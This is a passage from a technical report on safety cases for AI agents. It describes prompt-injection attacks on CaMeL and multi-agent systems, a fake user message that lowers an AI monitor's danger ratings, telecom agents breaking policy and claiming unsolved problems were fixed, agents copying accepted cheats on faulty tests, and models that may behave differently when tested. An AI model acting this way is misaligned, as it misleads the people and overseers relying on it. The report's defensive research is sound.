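Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that GPT-4o with no defence completed 83.0% of the tasks without an attack and carried out the attacker's instructions 57.7% of the time under attack. For CaMeL, they give published figures of 53.6% for tasks completed without an attack and zero for attacker's instructions carried out. CaMeL also needs about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output.

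Other tests show similar or larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. Some tasks, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file, require actions that a strict policy forbids.

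The privileged model also has to plan everything before it sees any data. If Priya's email says that the ward has moved and gives a number to call, the program above has no step for calling it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that committing to a plan this early caused most of the failures on ordinary tasks. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

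Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they must allow for whatever appears next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents and reports that they kept up to 57% of their performance. On a ward, delay may matter more than the extra text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) puts the delay at more than 10 seconds when the quarantined model has to process ten emails.

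### Gaps between protected parts

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, which is not always enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent put the summary into a message for a third agent. The third agent treated that message as a trusted instruction from its user, so it sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

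Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for anything derived from a tool's output, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

CaMeL's interpreter is part of the trusted base, but it can treat a variable as public when its value reveals a secret. Garby and colleagues show how a program could use this flaw to reveal whether a bank balance is high. The program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when that change takes place, so the variable stays public when the balance is high. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter and has the same flaw.

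Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter, LLMbda, and proved in Lean that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. An agent built on it completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's program had used a command called "endorse", which marks untrusted data as trusted, so the guarantee no longer covers that data. Without the command, the agent blocked the attack but failed more ordinary tasks.

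### Permission that expires

CaMeL decides whether to allow an action immediately before it happens. In larger organisations, hours may pass between approval and action, and circumstances may change. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose a signed, short-lived permission for each action an agent takes on important computer systems:

1. The agent, which has no passwords or keys of its own, proposes a change.
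2. An "airlock" turns the proposal into a precise description of the change, attaches the evidence for it, and estimates how much harm it could do. Riskier changes need more checks or human approval.
3. If the proposal passes, the airlock signs a certificate for that exact change, with an expiry time.
4. A separate "broker" checks that the certificate is valid, that nobody has revoked it, and that the system has not changed too much since approval. Only then does the broker make the change.

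Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies a similar idea to a trading agent. Each order carries a version number for the agent's current authority. If the market becomes more volatile than the conditions the agent was tested in, its limits shrink and the version number increases. An order approved under the old version then fails at the last check, even if already queued. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. Both designs help meet Huang's condition that the state a gate checks must be the state in force when the action takes place.

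Zabolotnii's "runtime assurance contract" blocks an action if any mandatory check fails or gives no answer. Adding up risk scores instead can let a serious problem through. In one vendor's example, the system intervenes only when the weighted total reaches 0.6, but a message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's password scores only 0.38 if nothing else about it looks suspicious. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warning signals, a weighted total gives the same decisions as mandatory checks only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one warning is enough to block the action.

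Combining checks correctly does not help if none of them detects the problem. Zabolotnii's checks, adjusted after a first run, caught all 87 violations in Zabolotnii's own test cases. When an AI model from another company wrote new cases without seeing the checks, the checks missed 16 of the 62 violations they should have caught. The missed violations included passwords split across several lines.

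The guarantees behind these designs differ a good deal:

| Design | What the proof shows | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | Untrusted data cannot influence trusted results, for programs that do not use "endorse" | 16 banking tasks, with and without attacks, on three models |
| Multi-CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot add new actions to the plan, if the interpreter tracks data correctly | 949 attacks on each of five models |
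| Sovereign Assurance Boundary | In outline, the agent cannot make a change without a valid certificate, if systems accept changes only from the broker and nobody steals the signing key | 2,500 requests to a prototype |
| Runtime assurance contract | When a weighted score gives the same decisions as mandatory checks | Invented cases, mostly about changes to software |

He and Yu's proof assumes that every change goes through the broker. This is one of Anderson's three conditions and often the hardest to meet in practice. A hospital that adopted the design would still have to find every old password and maintenance account that can change its systems directly.

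### Limits of checking from outside

A gate cannot make an action happen. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) partly gets around this by checking the agent's whole program before it starts. In the paper's example, an agent handling security alerts must resolve or escalate each incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL cannot naturally express that rule because it checks one action at a time. CaMeLoT turns the program into a set of states and transitions, and a model checker looks for any path that ends with the ticket still open. If it finds one, the privileged model gets the path as feedback and tries again. The check ensures that the plan includes the required step, but the step can still fail if the ticketing system is down when the agent gets there.

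A gate can also use only the information in its inputs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a gate that compares the type of each action with the type the task requires. Of the cases the paper lists as problems, 14 (78%) involved an attack of the same type as the legitimate task, such as changing a scheduled payment when the user had asked for a different change. The gate also reduced task success by 13.9 percentage points in its strict form and 8.6 in an interactive one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a related attack in which a malicious web page misleads the quarantined model. The agent then follows a branch that its program allows but its user would not have wanted.

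The robot's guard has the same limitation if it needs machine learning to recognise people. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making such a guard different from the main system, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. If the planner mistakes a child sitting on the floor for a box, a guard trained on the same photographs might do so too. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers, in which each guard that uses AI has a simpler guard of its own, and the last guard uses only conventional software. For the robot, the last layer could be the rule to brake for any object, recognised or not.

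Braking is a reasonable last resort for a slow robot in a corridor, but not for every machine or place. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. Zabolotnii warns that a gate that blocks every uncertain case can delay medical care. Moving to a safer place can also go wrong. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the victim along the road. The fallback manoeuvre depended on the car correctly detecting where the pedestrian was.

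### Whether to rely on the model as well

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer safe use of AI because they consider aligning opaque models "an intractable problem". They argue that training can remove many faults but leaves huge numbers of rare ones, and they urge engineers to check such models from outside. An opinion piece, The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, adds that a model fails all three of Anderson's conditions because text it reads can change its behaviour, it can misuse its tools without any gate intervening, and nobody can fully analyse billions of parameters.

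Some evidence suggests that AI monitors share this weakness. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a language model rated the danger of each action out of 10, and any action rated 3 or higher waited for a person's decision. When the researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the action went ahead without human review.

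These are good reasons not to make a model the only safeguard, but weaker reasons to give up on making it reliable, especially where nobody can specify correct behaviour. Suppose the hospital's agent also drafts letters to family doctors about patients being discharged. A gate can check that each letter goes to the right doctor and mentions allergies, but it can't check whether the letter gives a fair account of the illness, because nobody has a rule for that. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is not easy to specify or check for general-purpose agents, even though failures can have serious consequences.

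They propose developing AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". A checker may well have an easier job than the agent, such as confirming that every drug in the letter appears in the patient's record. But checking whether the letter is fair is harder. Someone would have to make the checker reliable and show that it is, which is much the same problem they consider intractable for the agent.

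A better model also makes the gates more useful. The strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests lost the least performance when CaMeL restricted them. An agent that rarely proposes anything forbidden also causes fewer interruptions, so staff are more likely to read each request for approval. Models have also become harder to attack. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, and none of the 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5.

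Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into that last result, because other researchers have broken every leading model they tried by adapting their attacks to it. The same caution applies to AI filters. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from everything the agent read. On AgentDojo, this filter stopped every attack and preserved more of GPT-4o's performance than CaMeL did. On another benchmark, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, although some of those involved actions that were arguably harmless. The researchers conclude that existing benchmarks are too easy. Anderson made a similar point in 1972, arguing that when a team hired to break into a computer system fails, the system's security is still unknown.

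The two sides agree more than the slogans suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that both perspectives "have merit", and in 2025 they called improvements to models "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. The two sides still disagree about how much a safety case should rely on the model. Where engineers can write and enforce a rule, as with the robot's speed, the case should hold even if the planner issues the worst possible request. For the letters to doctors, the hospital must rely partly on the model, so the case should list the model's accuracy as a runtime promise and support it with evidence such as clinicians' reviews of a random sample.

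## Trials of AI agents against written rules

The usual evidence for a runtime promise about an AI agent is a trial. Testers give the agent a set of tasks, record what it does and compare that with what it should have done. Many trials check only the outcome, such as whether a customer's phone works at the end. A safety case often has to cover the agent's steps too, because an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule.

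### A telecom agent and twenty rules

Huang analysed 456 recordings from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent handles support requests for a telecom company. The agent attempted each of the 114 tasks four times. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, while another model played the customer. Newer models may follow the rules better, so the study is more useful as a comparison of checking methods than as a source of failure rates.

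The study takes 20 rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide, each in the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". People reviewed the rules and repaired two of them. Huang then added four checks, one at a time:

| Check | What it looks for | Runs it flagged | Running total | Runs that no other check flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | The run did not end as the task required | 231 | 231 | 7 |
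| Rule checker | The agent broke a rule | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | The agent's own findings did not justify what it did or said | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Warning monitor | The run so far resembles runs that failed the outcome check | 183 | 407 | 6 |

These figures leave out a formatting rule, against combining text and a tool call in one message, which the agent broke in 452 runs.

In one run, the agent looked up a suspended phone line and read that its contract had ended on 31 January 2025. The customer paid an overdue bill, and the agent restored the line before handing the customer over to a human colleague. Company policy forbids restoring a line after its contract has ended, but the outcome check required only the handover, so the run passed. This rule applied in 32 runs. The agent broke it in 30, and the outcome check passed 22 of those.

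In another run, the agent twice found that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes of data. It told the customer that there was plenty left, then sold them another gigabyte for $2. The agent had checked the usage and the price, as the rules required, so only the support check identifies what was wrong with the sale. Most of the support check's flags came from 112 runs in which the agent told the customer that the problem was solved, though no test had succeeded since its last change. Some of those problems may have been solved, so a flag from this check does not prove that the agent made a mistake.

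The monitor added the least, raising the total from 401 to 407 runs. All six added runs could be false alarms, because Huang set the monitor to raise false alarms on no more than 10% of runs, and it flagged 22 of the 225 runs (9.8%) that had passed the outcome check. It also missed all 30 forbidden restorations because it was trained only on outcomes. When Huang retrained it on violations of the rule against these restorations, it flagged 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

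The monitor and the outcome check agreed on 161 failed runs, compared with about 93 expected by chance. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the monitor was trained on the outcome check's verdicts. A second program, written separately, reached the same verdict as the rule checker on every rule in every run. That is good evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't show that the rule checker interprets the company's policy correctly, because both programs used the same reading of it.

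No check flagged the remaining 49 runs. They may contain faults that none of the four checks looks for.

### Four strengths of claim

Huang's four types of claim are easier to tell apart when applied to these results:

- Exact: with a suitable gate in place, the agent never restores a line after reading that its contract has ended.
- Test suite: the agent identified the customer before changing an account in all 302 runs where that rule applied.
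- Risk bound: on tasks like these, the agent makes two tool calls in one message at most 2.6% of the time, with 95% confidence.
- Descriptive: the monitor flagged 161 of the 231 runs that failed the outcome check.

To support the exact claim, Huang replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate, which blocked all of them. The gate's design guarantees that it would block any other forbidden restoration too, provided that every restoration goes through the gate and the gate keeps the contract record it needs.

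The guarantee covers only the agent with the gate, which is a different deployment from the one in the recordings. Nobody restarted the agent after a refusal to see what it would do next. It might apologise and pass the customer to a colleague, or it might claim that the line was working. Seven of the 20 rules had no recorded violations in the original runs, but there is no evidence on whether the agent with the gate would follow them. A safety case that listed the one exact guarantee alongside those seven results would combine evidence about two different systems.

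### What a check cannot observe

Huang proves that if two runs look identical to a checker, but the agent kept a rule in only one of them, the checker must be wrong about at least one run. A more sophisticated checker does not help unless it has more information.

If a telecom customer's contract has ended but nobody has updated the database, the recording looks the same as if the contract were still running. A checker can therefore tell whether the agent restored a line after reading that the contract had ended, but not whether the contract had actually ended. The hospital robot's log has the same weakness when the scanner misses someone.

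The person assessing a run can also know more than the agent did. Four of the telecom rules depend on which fault the benchmark's designers had planted, and the agent never received that information. The agent broke one of these rules in 132 of the 224 runs where the rule applied, but it had no direct way of knowing when the rule applied.

The checks miss other failures because nobody has written down the requirement being broken. An agent that reports only facts that favour one decision could pass all four checks, since every fact it gives is true.

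### Why good outcomes put no limit on broken rules

Suppose that trials show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the hospital robot's deliveries fail by arriving late or at the wrong ward. This puts no limit on how often the robot pushes in front of patients, because it might do so on every successful delivery. Each violation happens in either a failed delivery or a successful one, so

P(rule broken) ≤ P(delivery fails) + P(delivery succeeds but rule broken).

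The outcome trials, however many are run, can set an upper limit on only the first term. To set one on the second, the hospital would have to review successful deliveries for violations. If that review showed, again with 95% confidence, that at most 2% of all deliveries succeed but break the rule, the total would be at most 3%. Confidence in that total would be at least 90%, because each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

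Even checking the rule directly leaves some doubt. The telecom agent never broke the rule against making two tool calls in one message, which applied in all 456 runs. If it broke the rule on a proportion *p* of tasks, the probability of a clean record on 114 independent tasks would be (1 − *p*)^114. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 2.6%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit. For a robot making 200 deliveries a day, that rate would mean about five violations daily.

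Counting all 456 runs as independent would lower the limit to 0.66%, but Huang considers this too optimistic because the four attempts at each task are likely to be alike. The 2.6% limit applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, which were not drawn at random from real customers' calls. It also depends on how the rule is worded. In one run the agent sold data to a customer who had plenty, but this did not count as a violation of "check usage before selling more data".

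### Getting it right every time

Some requirements cannot be checked from a single run because they concern several runs at once, such as giving the same answer whenever someone asks the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar questions, and the researchers put each question to a model six times.

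The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers calculated that these models would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, a total of 16 correct answers, 85.8% of the time on average.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 70% (0.978^16). The actual figure was higher because the model got a few questions wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right every time. Asking such a model the same question again adds little information, which supports Huang's decision to count tasks rather than runs. Other models were less predictable. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

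Success on one question was also a poor predictor of success on similar ones. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any error had errors on only one of their four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. A manufacturer that tests three versions of a situation should therefore be cautious about a fourth.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general. Individual people also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the first questions in each family correctly. The models had no tools and gave a single reply, so the results do not directly measure how agents perform on longer tasks, though longer tasks usually give small error rates more chances to add up.

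### Agents that see each other's work

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid forbade them to write code to suit particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

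Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat could lead other agents to cheat by showing them how or by suggesting that cheating was allowed. Vaid tested these explanations separately by keeping the cheat the same and changing only what the record said about it. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalised, so apparent permission mattered. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated, so the example had an effect even without apparent permission.

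Instructions could also give agents permission to cheat. When Vaid truthfully told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. Adding the sentence was enough to make that good result out of date.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

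Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem no agent cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Those cases may cover only 14 problems, because most of Vaid's experiments reached 84 cases by trying 14 problems six times each. If so, counting problems by Huang's method gives an upper limit of about 19% on the rate of cheating.

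All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results do not measure how often agents in ordinary use would start cheating. But the experiments show that the records an agent can read are part of the deployment to be tested. If the hospital's booking agents share a log, the manufacturer should test them with a realistic one that includes some entries in which another agent broke a rule and nobody objected.

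### Arguing that a model cannot do something

Developers of general-purpose models also use trials to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish this from two other kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm, even without safeguards.
- Control: the model could not cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place.
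- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm, but will consistently behave well.

Unlike a trustworthiness argument, an inability argument does not depend on a runtime promise about the model, which is a large part of its appeal. Goemans and colleagues call it the simplest and best understood of the three types of argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case, with evidence that the model stays below a "red line" for each dangerous ability.

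Goemans and colleagues work out an inability argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer identifies ways in which the model could cause harm, starting with those that need the least skill. One example is helping a non-expert to attack vital infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. The developer chooses practice tasks that stand in for the ability, such as breaking into a computer set up for the purpose.
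3. The developer tests the model, on its own or with people using it, and shows that the results fall short of the apprentice's.

The argument fails if the practice tasks are a poor substitute for real attacks, or if the tests do not elicit the model's full capabilities.

An agent that must follow a rule has to succeed every time, whereas an attacker may need a model to succeed only once. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, someone who tried four times would have a 76% chance of at least one success. A tester who tried three times would have a 34% chance of seeing none, and might conclude that the model could not complete the attack. AISI has also found that letting agents use more computing changes their measured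 ability, so a model may fail because the tester allowed it too little.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) reviews a real inability argument, in which Google DeepMind claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The six reviewers praised the argument's clarity but could not tell exactly what system it covered. "AI model" might mean the language model alone or include its tools and memory, and "internal deployment" might mean use by a small group of researchers or by the whole of Google.

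The reviewers also questioned the premise that severe harm requires great skill at avoiding detection. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having concealed anything. A model that is very bad at concealment could cause a similar accident if it had permission to release updates.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case and lists several open defeaters. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. New tools or a longer memory may give a model abilities that it lacked when tested. DeepMind's two main claims about the model rest on the same testing method, so a flaw in the method could undermine both. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument and relying on control.

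Even a sound inability argument covers only part of what a buyer needs. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that safety cases for the most advanced models consider dangerous abilities apart from any particular deployment. A model that cannot break into a power station might still send the hospital's robot to the wrong ward with someone else's medicine. Habli and colleagues therefore want the argument about the model to be one part of a case for the whole system.

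### How quickly an inability argument expires

Evidence that one model lacks an ability does not show that its successor lacks it. But according to the external review, DeepMind's approach assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, so will any model developed before the next scheduled test. The reviewers object that developers are deliberately improving many of the tested abilities. They want a safety case to justify how long it remains valid and specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

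Forecasts of that period have gone out of date. AISI measures cyber ability by how long human experts would need for the tasks that a model can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. If a developer judges that models could safely handle tasks four times as long as they do now, that margin of two doublings would last 16 months on the first estimate and about nine on the second.

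After Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in April, AISI built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, while the two Astra models had succeeded in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right condition for testing an inability claim because such a claim is supposed to hold without them. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

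A safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol could truthfully have cited its failures on Zero Energy, but the same argument would have been false for GPT-6 Astra. Another evaluator, Irregular, found a similar jump between the two models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easiest group of challenges and from 17% to 39% on the second hardest. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, so a developer could still argue that Astra lacks that level of skill, but would need to repeat the test for each new model.

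When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the assurance case has to rely on control or trustworthiness. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. It responded by strengthening the model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that in tests that tried to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

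That is a large improvement, but the result again comes from a trial of how a model behaves. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI can detect and stop repeated attempts. OpenAI says that its safeguards now take better account of earlier conversations, and that it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

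## Failure statistics, and what a proof adds to them

A safety case often has to support a numerical estimate of risk, such as the chance that a robot hits someone during a year's work. Counting failures is the most direct way to get that estimate, but it takes too long when failures are rare. A proof can reduce the observation needed if someone can estimate the probability that the system has no dangerous faults.

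### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose that the hospital robot fails to give way in a proportion *p* of its encounters with people, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The probability of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper limit on *p*, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. The robot's 2,000 encounters without a failure give a limit of about 3/2,000, or one failure in 667 encounters. The same rule gives the 2.6% limit for the telecom agent's 114 tasks.

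The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one record in 20 of this length would be free of failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed before the trials. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. The rule also works for rates per hour or per mile, with *n* as the number of hours or miles.

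The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider testing feasible for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, provided that the trials include each kind of situation as often as real use does and the testers recognise every failure. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a probability that low takes 30,000 tests without a failure.

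Getting the mix of test situations right can be difficult. On his SRI page, Rushby mentions a set of driving scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half required 5,287. A tester who ran only the 26 cases would learn nothing about the rest, however many times they repeated them.

### Flight hours and road deaths

US aviation guidance requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of an aircraft type. Engineers usually express this as a chance of one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and Rushby show how this figure could come from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of failure to prevent, so each must occur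 less than once in a billion hours.

To demonstrate that rate by testing, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. The fleet would take 10,000 years to fly them. A thousand simulators running day and night would take about 340 years, and engineers would also have to show that the simulators were realistic.

The classic statements of this problem are two 1993 papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) cite both for the conclusion that demonstrating ultra-high reliability would take an infeasible amount of testing. They add that this would be true even if the tests matched real use exactly and the testers never misjudged a result. The problem still arises in practice, as when the developers of one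 British reactor design claimed a probability of failure on demand of one in a billion for its combined safety systems.

Road deaths are more common, so drawing conclusions about them takes fewer miles. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless car service would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. It would need 303 million miles to show the same against NHTSA's estimated rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

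Those distances apply only if there are no deaths. If the service's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would still have some deaths, and it would probably need more than 5 billion miles to show that it was better than human drivers.

### The record of a driverless car service

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police.

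| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than the human rate predicts, which implies that it had about three. The 95% upper limit on its rate is then 7.8 crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.029 per million miles. That is about a seventh of the human rate, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Waymo also had far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (7, where the human rate predicts 93), cyclists (9, where it predicts 65) and motorcyclists (8, where it predicts 43).

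A company has an obvious interest in such a comparison, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion by a different method. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

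About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, which somewhat favors Waymo in the injury comparison. But empty cars do not explain the reduction in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

For the rarer outcomes, there is much less to go on:

- **Deaths.** Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and says that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in their 50 million miles, but at the human rate they would have expected only 1.1 fatal crashes. A service no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same clean record.
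- **Crashes with cyclists.** Teoh and colleagues counted three. That is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be far lower or far higher. Waymo's longer record settles the question for injuries to cyclists.
- **Head-on crashes.** Waymo reports nine in which an airbag deployed, where the human rate predicts 13. The difference is not statistically significant.
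- **Freeways and snow.** Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and these cities get little snow.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that crashing less often than people does not make a service safe, because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses its crash record only afterwards, to check that the process works.

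### Adding a probability of fault-freeness

A long record without failures gives only limited assurance about the future. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *t* demands without a failure, the chance that the system survives another *t* is (*t* + 1)/(2*t* + 1), which is about one half when *t* is large.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how much an assessor can gain by starting from a probability of fault-freeness, *P*. This is the assessor's probability that the system contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. A fault-free system never has that failure, so the probability that the assessed system completes any length of service without that failure is at least *P*.

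Zhao and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a system that must have a 99% chance of never failing. If it will face 100 demands in its lifetime, its probability of failure on demand must be no more than about one in 10,000. That limit falls to about one in 100,000 for 1,000 demands and one in a million for 10,000. A 99% probability that the system is free of faults meets the requirement in all three cases.

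*P* alone does not show how often the system might fail if it does have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software that is 90% likely to be fault-free but, if faulty, would fail on 1% of flights. The chance of a catastrophe on the first flight would be one in 1,000, which no regulator would accept. Test results help to rule out this kind of fault.

Let *q* be the probability of failure on demand if the system is faulty. The chance that it survives the first *t* demands is *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*t*, because a fault-free system is certain to survive and a faulty one survives with probability (1 − *q*)^*t*. Replacing *t* with 2*t* gives the chance of surviving twice as many. After *t* clean demands, the chance of surviving *t* more is therefore

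[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(2*t*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*t*].

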